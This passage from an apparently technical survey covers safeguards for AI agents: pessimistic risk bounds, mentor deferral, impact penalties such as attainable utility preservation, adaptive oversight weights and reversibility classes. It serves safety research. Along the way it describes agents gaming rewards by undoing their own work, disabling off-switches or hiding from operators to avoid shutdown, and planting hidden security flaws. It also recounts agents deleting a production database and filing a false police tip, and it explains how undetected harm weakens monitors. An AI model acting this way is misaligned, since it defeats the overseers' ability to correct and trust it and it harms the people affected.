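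In one household run, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The screen blocked this and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip could not be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output mentioned that the strip was still live but gave the action a risk score of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the screen allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. A fixed rule against pouring water next to live equipment would have blocked both attempts.

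Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, suggest one reason why a model's predictions often have little effect on its choices. They studied 1,590 decisions in a text-based household game, where they could calculate the best action exactly. Showing a model the true result of each option raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points. When the model predicted the results itself, this share changed by at most 1.2 points. The most useful thing to know was whether an action was possible, and the models either got this wrong in their predictions or had already taken it into account.

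Predictions from a better-informed model helped. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, chose correctly 5.0 points more often with predictions from Qwen3.8-27B, while the larger models did worse with Llama's predictions. This test measured task performance, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that changing the predictor is not enough. Blocking raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own predictions, but by only 2.7 points with Gemini's predictions and 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

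Self-prediction helped more over whole games, raising Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. But a note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier raised it to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that most of the benefit came from reminding the agent of what it already knew. A developer may get much of this benefit with less compute by having the screen look up relevant facts. For Alex's file, the screen could check who last opened it and which scheduled jobs load it.

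### Preparing for the worst plausible model

These screens usually rely on a single world model, which may be wrong without any visible sign. Other methods use many possible models and screen actions more cautiously when those models disagree. It matters whether these methods require the true outcome to be among the possibilities they include.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that starts with a set of world models and a weight for each, representing how plausible it is. The agent updates the weights as it observes the world. At each step it works as follows:

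1. It takes the most plausible models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It chooses the plan for which this worst case is best.
4. It lets a trusted mentor choose the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy and the true world produce the same observations, so no evidence can make the agent favour one over the other. If β, the agent's level of pessimism, is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and the worst case for any action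 that causes the event is zero reward. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

If the copy starts with weight *v*, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/*v*. When *v* is 0.001, a β of 99.99% makes this probability at least 90%. With β at 95%, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Simple events tend to have higher weights in such a system, so the same guarantee requires less pessimism for them than for complicated events.

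The developers do not have to describe the event or even think of it (decision theorists call this unawareness), as long as the agent's models cover it. But those models must include the true world, and the agent must give it a weight above zero. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set of models broad enough to contain every world that a computer program could simulate. With a set that broad, the assumption is mild, but the calculations are impossible in practice.

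The guarantee also applies to harmless events. An agent that had never submitted a form would leave the first one to its mentor, whether it was a library search or a police tip. Over time, the agent asks less often and does at least as well as the mentor. But once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer covers it and the agent may repeat it, so the mentor has to be someone who would not send the false tip.

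### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a screen that can check any agent's actions. It compares the screen to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, a correct member in the minority may be outvoted. If it uses the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the danger, but one member with an absurd theory could block everything. The paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

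Suppose a screen has three theories about Alex's old file.

| Theory | Weight | Probability that deleting the file causes harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing uses the file | 90% | 1% |
| A program uses it but can rebuild it | 8% | 5% |
| A colleague's demonstration needs it | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is 2.5%, so a screen that blocks actions above 10% would allow the deletion. The cautious rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and estimates the harm at 5%. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three, estimates the harm at 60% and blocks the deletion.

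Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate during the run. If the theory about the demonstration is true and started at 2%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.001. They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. Given enough data, the screen can use the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. An agent's observations seldom meet this condition, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

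Both results require the true theory to have a weight above zero. If nobody had included the theory about the demonstration, the highest estimate would be 5% however small α was, and the screen would allow the deletion. Applying the included theories more cautiously cannot correct for a missing one.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average reward depended on hidden features, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. When α was close to zero, the screen rejected almost every lever, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to one, the screen usually underestimated the harm of dangerous levers. At values in between, it did about as well as a screen that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

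Small risks add up over many actions. Each game in the experiment lasted up to 25 turns. If a screen allows a 10% risk of an explosion on every turn, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is about 93%. For an agent that takes 300 actions, even a 0.1% risk per action gives a 26% chance of harm. A developer should therefore set the risk limit for the whole run first and derive the limit for each action from it.

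No one can yet use these bounds with a general agent. Bengio and colleagues do not know how to calculate the weights efficiently, find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, or allow for errors in a neural network that estimates both. A complete theory of the agent's environment would also be far too large to work with, so they suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as a person might imagine one way a plan could go wrong without modelling everything else.

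### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also learn what a careful person would do, without predicting the outcome. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They score the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, because some mistakes are irreversible, and calculate this by multiplying its chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

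Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, any method either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They then give a method for cases where the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that ordinary learning methods could learn if mistakes were harmless. Over a long run, this method's rate of questions approaches zero and its performance approaches the mentor's.

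*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns this into a rule that can be added to an ordinary learning method. The agent works out which action the ordinary method would take, then searches its records for the most similar earlier situation paired with that action. If the two situations are close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks for help.

The threshold for "close enough" has to balance safety against the number of questions. For a run of *T* steps in which *n* numbers describe each situation, the paper uses a threshold of *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 1). Over 10,000 steps, this is about 0.05 if two numbers describe a situation and 0.43 if ten do. If each number ranges from 0 to 1, two situations 0.43 apart are not very similar. Describing a web page takes far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would become useful only after an enormous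 number of steps.

The similarity measure also has to reflect consequences. An agent that compared web pages only by layout could complete a library search, then treat a police tip form as familiar and submit it without asking.

These methods do not require the true outcome to be among the agent's hypotheses, because the agent learns the mentor's choices instead of predicting consequences. But the mentor has to choose safely, even in unfamiliar situations. If the agent asked Alex before deleting the old files, Alex would probably say yes, having forgotten about the demonstration.

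## Penalising actions with large effects

An agent that knew nothing about the demonstration might still have kept Alex's file if deleting things had been penalised. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, have tried subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on an *impact measure*, a number that grows with how much the agent changes the world. It is meant to discourage side effects without anyone having to name them.

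Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A developer could subtract points for broken vases, but only if they anticipated that a vase might be in the way. A ban on all irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use these two cases to argue for a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Going around the vase takes the robot only a few extra seconds, so a modest penalty is enough to protect it. The reward for making the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, so the cooking robot still breaks them.

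Most proposals have the same form:

total reward = task reward − λ × *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developer chooses. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why penalising change in general could work. People have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so a large unrequested change is more likely to be bad than good. The paper calls this a coarse approximation.

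### Counting what stays within reach

An obvious choice for *d* is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one irreversible thing, because it then can't return at all. The penalty is therefore the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every possible state instead of only the baseline:

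*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(Reach(*b*, *x*) − Reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

*S* is the set of all states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum Σ runs over every state *x* in *S*. Reach(*s*, *x*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It equals γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ (gamma) is a discount factor such as 0.99. If the outcome of a step is uncertain, it is the highest average of γᴺ that any way of acting can achieve. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x* and 0 if the agent can never get there. Because of the "max", the agent is penalised for states that become harder to reach but gets no credit for those that become easier.

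Suppose a file can be in its folder, in an archive or deleted. Moving it between the folder and the archive takes one step, as does deleting it from either place, and a deleted file cannot be recovered. In the baseline, the file stays in its folder. Archiving it puts the folder state one step away, so that state's reach falls from 1 to 0.99, and the penalty is 0.01/3, or about 0.003. Deleting it makes both other states unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 0.99)/3, or about 0.66.

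With more files, the penalty is higher for several deletions than for one, but each deletion adds less than the one before. If γ is 1 and the files are independent, each deletion removes two thirds of the states still reachable. The total penalty is therefore 0.67 after one deletion, 0.89 after two and 0.96 after three. All later deletions together add less than 0.04, even if there are a hundred of them.

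Relative reachability also requires a list of all the states. Twenty such files have about 3.5 billion possible states, and the exact method compares every pair of them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not practical beyond very small environments, and suggest using a set of representative states.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the list of states with a much shorter list of goals. It comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Besides the task, the developer supplies some *auxiliary goals*, which the agent doesn't pursue. The agent only estimates how well it could achieve each of them if it tried, and pays for actions that change these estimates:

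Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

In these formulas, *s* is the current state, *a* is the proposed action and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for the task. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same whether the developer measures the goals in tens or in thousands.

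Suppose an agent must clear an old file out of a folder and can either archive or delete it. Its three auxiliary goals are to repeat an old experiment, answer email and run a demonstration.

| | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attainable value: repeat the experiment | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Attainable value: answer email | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Attainable value: run the demonstration | 6 | 5 | 2 |
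| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Task reward | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| AUP reward if λ = 1 | 0 | 4.96 | 5.58 |
| AUP reward if λ = 4 | 0 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Before scaling, the penalty for archiving is 1, because someone would have to restore the file before the demonstration. The penalty for deleting is 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Archiving is better when 5 − λ/24 exceeds 6 − 10λ/24, which is when λ exceeds 24/9, or about 2.67. If λ exceeds 120, even archiving has a scaled penalty larger than its reward, so the agent does nothing.

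Now suppose the developer had chosen only the email goal. Its value is 8 in every column, so both penalties are zero and the agent deletes the file however large λ is. The method does not penalise an effect that leaves the value of every auxiliary goal unchanged. The developer no longer has to list outcomes, but still has to anticipate bad ones well enough to choose goals that they would affect.

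AUP penalises gains in attainable value as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so hiding from its operators would raise the attainable value of every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. But penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If an agent repaired a fault and raised the attainable value of the email goal from 8 to 12, it would receive a penalty of 4.

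### What to compare an action with

Each of the usual baselines gives the agent a reason to do something odd.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Odd behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the run began | It prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start | It undoes its own good work |
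| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | It ignores harm that comes later, unless it looks ahead |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state baseline with a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent that is only passing through has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. On a company's server, the same baseline would give an agent a reason to stop employees from deleting their own files.

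Under the inaction baseline, the agent is not penalised for what other people do, because it would have happened anyway. But when the task is to prevent something, the baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent told to renew a web address could renew it and then cancel the renewal.

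Stepwise inaction penalises each change once, at the step that causes it, so breaking the vase later does not reduce the agent's penalty. But a comparison one step ahead can miss most of an effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent whose operators will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth 250. If it does nothing now, the goal is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250.

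The remedy is to simulate several further steps in which the agent does nothing, and compare the results. This creates other problems. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that may not act again in the simulation can plan a jump but not the landing. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to do so. The agent should undo the effect of its action here but not in the belt example, and no existing baseline distinguishes the two cases. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to protect whatever follows from completing the task, such as the intact vase, while letting the agent undo its other effects.

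Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent judged against doing nothing would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a different reference point, from a blog post by Kosoy, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a person. Kosoy proposes it for judging performance, not for measuring side effects, but it would suit a driving agent better than doing nothing.

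### The gridworld experiments

The early tests took place in gridworlds, simulated rooms of a few dozen squares. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five. In each, the agent could finish its task with or without one particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nothing can move it;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling its own off-switch;
- rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt;
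- stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

The agent's reward did not account for these side effects, and the auxiliary goals were random. This table shows which versions behaved as well as possible in each room.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
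| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, charging only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last version did best, but it planned with a perfect model of the room. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains, so the table is stronger evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure effects on goals or on states.

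Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the sushi, the vase and a box that the agent could push into a corner. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three faults. Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so those two rooms test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour, and only the box tests whether it prevents any. The researchers also chose the weight for each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden safety score, which a developer who needs an impact measure would not have.

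### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The level also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. A level has billions of possible states, and a disturbance can spread for a long time. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in environments of this size.

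Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP with a single auxiliary goal on four SafeLife tasks and compared it with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---:|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
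| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, usually with little loss of reward. A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced them more on two tasks, but agents earned less reward with it. On the task with random cells, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

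The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, AUP with the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The researchers also tested the agents on their training levels, and agents trained on more levels tended to cause more side effects. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

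### Whether random goals are enough

If random goals work, nobody has to choose the goals, so the listing problem doesn't return. Turner and colleagues explain that random goals might work because different goals tend to depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and wrecking a machine interferes with making every product that depends on it. An action that ruins what people care about will therefore probably also ruin some goal picked at random. Five random goals were enough in the gridworld with the crate.

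The evidence from SafeLife is weaker than the phrase "a single randomly generated goal" suggests. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarise the agent's observations as one number. The auxiliary goal was to maximise that number. Nobody chose this goal by hand, but it depended on the features that varied most in SafeLife. When the researchers used an arbitrary formula instead, it worked well on the task with random cells but reduced side effects only slightly on the other three.

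Using more goals should also help the penalty detect more kinds of damage, and in the gridworlds it did. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues and which they could not explain. They also suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain some of the higher rewards. The side-effect score counts only green cells, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents did other kinds of damage.

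A more basic limit is that AUP measures what the agent itself can still achieve. After sending the false tip in Philadelphia, the model could open pages, fill in forms and finish its task as before. Nearly any goal picked at random from what a browser displays would have been just as attainable with or without the tip, so the penalty would have been close to zero. Including a goal such as "keep detectives free for real leads" would have raised the penalty, but only someone who had already thought of the harm would have included it. Relative reachability would have penalised the tip without such a goal if the description of the state included the police department's records.

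### Large changes and bad changes

An impact measure that ignores whether a change is good or bad can also steer an agent towards the worse option. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. One process releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and another releases a little poison. The agent chooses the poisonous process because it releases less waste. No value of λ corrects this, because a higher value only leads the agent to shut the plant. The developer can penalise poison more heavily than oxygen, but only after working out which substances are poisonous.

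Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects. If walking across a field changes next month's weather, every action differs greatly from inaction, and the penalty rules out nearly all of them. Lowering λ until the agent acts again may allow real damage. Developers often start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent becomes useful, but the useful range can be so narrow that they skip it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

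Lindner and colleagues also suggest using the measure to decide when the agent should ask the developer, instead of deducting it from the reward. This use suits screening best. In the file example, a rule that refers any action with a penalty above 5 to a person would let the agent archive the file without asking but require it to ask before deleting it.

Recent work on language-model agents has mostly penalised harms that the researchers name. *RLVP* (2026) finds that an agent trained only on penalties for forbidden steps learns to do nothing, but that the same penalties work once the agent also earns a reward for the result. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), software agents ask one another for favours, some of which can break an absent team's work. Penalising this harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours set as traps. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted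 from 77.5% to 70.5%, so agents also gave less useful help. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluation rather than in training. One such evaluation, *HarvestBench* (2026), measures whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions don't mention.

### A weight that adjusts itself

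Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents and avoid two of its difficulties, the need to calculate attainable values and the need to guess λ.

In their method, several evaluators score each action the agent is considering. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a fixed rule or anything else that returns a number. The penalty is the total difference between the scores of an action and those of a *fallback*, a cautious action that is always available:

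Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

Here *qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is evaluator *i*'s score for action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is the fallback. The agent takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*s*, *a*) − λΔ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is its own estimate of how useful the action is. As in AUP, the penalty is the same whether the evaluators score an action far above the fallback or equally far below it.

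After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

λ(*t*+1) = λ(*t*) + η(loss − target)

The target is the average loss the developer is willing to accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one violation.

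This rule comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed for machines that act on unreliable predictions (*Conformal Decision Theory*, 2023). In one of their examples, a simulated robot crosses a square among pedestrians and adjusts how much weight it gives to keeping its distance. It crossed without collisions when η was large enough, but when η was close to zero it adapted too slowly and hit people.

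The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. Over *n* actions, λ changes by η times the difference between the total loss and *n* times the target. Rearranging this gives:

average loss = target + (final λ − initial λ) / (η*n*)

Overman and Bayati prove that λ cannot grow without limit, so the last term shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. When λ is above a threshold λ̄, the penalty outweighs the advantage of every action except the fallback, so the agent always takes the fallback. The fallback causes no loss, so λ comes down again. The average loss is therefore at most the target plus ((λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1)/*n*.

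This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent has chosen. Unlike the bounds of Bengio and colleagues, it does not require the true theory of the world to be among those the system considers. But it may become useful only after many actions. Suppose λ starts at 0, the threshold is 2, η is 0.1 and the target is 5%. The guaranteed limit is then 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000.

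### Results in MACHIAVELLI

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. They ran each setting ten times, with 100 steps per run.

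| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | *Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations were within three percentage points of the target every time. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target did not reduce the reward, since the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 is well within the variation between runs. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target cut violations by almost three quarters and kept 76% of the reward.

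The games come with human annotations, but Overman and Bayati had a language model, Sonnet 4.5, count the violations in each action, using the same 13 categories. The action with the fewest violations became the fallback, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The fallback therefore scores 0.0% by definition, even in scenes where every choice was wrong. Any lie that Sonnet overlooked affected neither the fallback nor the loss. The results show that the controller can hold a measured rate near its target, but not how close the measured rate was to the real one.

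In a separate simulation, an agent crossed a grid whose animal population rose and fell with the seasons. With the adjustable weight, the agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed weight, at nearly the same violation rate. It did so by taking more risks in winter, when there were fewer animals. In one 70-step comparison, it did less harm than fixed-weight AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so harming one raised λ as much as harming fifty.

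### A safe fallback and visible losses

The guarantee depends on a fallback that causes no loss in any state, and Lekeufack and colleagues warn that one does not always exist. An agent that edits documents can usually stop and wait, but if an agent has switched off a shop's old payment system and not yet started the new one, stopping prevents every customer from paying. Its developer would have to prepare a different fallback for each stage of the job, which at this stage could be switching the old system back on.

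At least one evaluator must also score each harmful action differently from the fallback. Otherwise the penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop the action. AUP's auxiliary goals have a similar weakness, but it is easier to correct here because an evaluator that reads the text of a police tip can give a false one a low score without anyone having listed false tips beforehand.

The requirement that the system observe its losses is harder to meet. In a second experiment, an agent tried to fix 300 real software faults, and on about half of them it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten evaluators each saw the proposed change and four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the accepted changes contained a planted flaw, compared with 55.0% when the agent always used the most thorough solution. The agent fixed 14.3% of the faults,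 compared with 29.0% with the most thorough solution and 12.0% with the fallback, its quickest attempt.

The controller received immediate feedback on whether it had accepted a flaw, because the researchers had planted them all. A company whose agent hides a flaw may learn of it months later or never. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to *D* actions adds only *D*/*n* to the bound. But the tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, that delay is 7,200 actions, and the extra term stays above one percentage point until the agent has taken 720,000 actions.

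Harm that nobody discovers is worse for the method than harm discovered late. Undiscovered harm is recorded as zero loss, so λ falls and the agent acts less cautiously. If people discover half of all violations, a controller that holds the rate of discovered violations at 5% allows a true rate of 10%. Overman and Bayati also prove a bound for noisy observations whose errors cancel out over time, but the errors from consistently missing the same kind of harm do not cancel out.

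A long harmless period lowers λ, and without a lower limit λ would become negative. The agent would then gain by departing from the fallback, so Overman and Bayati never let λ fall below zero in the software experiment.

They also say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A 5% target allows about 15 full losses in 300 actions. With a target of zero, λ never falls, but in the earlier example the bound would still permit 21 losses before the agent became cautious enough. A shop could accept that many losses while its controller learned if each was a wrong refund, but not if each was a deleted database.

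### When the agent cannot see the state

Relative reachability and AUP compare states, so they work only as well as the agent can observe those states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that this limits existing impact measures to simple environments such as gridworlds, because an agent in the open world can observe only a small part of what it affects. The SafeLife results do not refute this objection. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated AUP where much of the state is hidden.

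*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to such environments by using the agent's beliefs about the state instead of the state itself. The low-impact goal ranks above the task, so the agent can't sacrifice it for a better result. Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the probability of violations that holds even if the agent has learned its goals with some error. Like the cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues, this method helps only with possibilities that the agent already considers.

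Overman and Bayati's evaluators can work with a partial view, as they did with four random files. But someone still has to observe the losses, which may occur in systems that neither the agent nor its developer can see.

Osogami would judge agents by their sequences of actions instead, because an agent can always observe what it has done. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100 actions in a row without human involvement. This method needs no description of the world, but it assumes that each single action is harmless under normal conditions, since developers can identify and remove harmful ones in advance. But at PocketOS, the agent deleted the production database with a single request, using a token whose owner did not know it allowed deletion.

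## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have done little harm if the company could have reversed the deletion within minutes, even if nobody had foreseen it or its effect on people collecting rental cars. Even when nobody can predict what actions will do, a screen can favor those whose outcomes people can inspect and then reverse.

Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's deletions is a mistake that costs €10,000. With permanent deletion, the expected cost is €100 per deletion. If deleted files go to a recycle bin instead, and people notice 90% of the mistakes in time and spend €50 restoring each file, the expected cost falls to €10.45. A screen can rank the recycle bin above permanent deletion without using any of these figures or predicting what a missing file would lead to. But €10 of the €10.45 comes from mistakes that nobody notices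 in time.

### Reversal, compensation and time limits

An *exact reversal* restores the earlier state completely, such as moving a file back to its old folder. *Compensation* produces a different state that the people affected can accept. A shop that charges a customer by mistake can refund the money, but the customer has still been without it for a few days. Either may be possible only *within a time limit*, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows for undoing a deletion. An effect is *irreversible* if no later action can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the change.

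Researchers put the same action in different classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies it as destructive, because the recipients have read it. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained someone's medical records.

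Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
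| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An insurance contract needs an exact rule for which actions count at all. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insurance that charges for the risk of each action before the agent takes it. Only *side-effect-bearing* actions carry a charge. An action is side-effect-bearing if it meets two conditions:

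- Compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of what happens next to something outside the agent that the contract names, such as a ledger, a database or messages to third parties.
- The agent alone cannot undo the change freely and instantly, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

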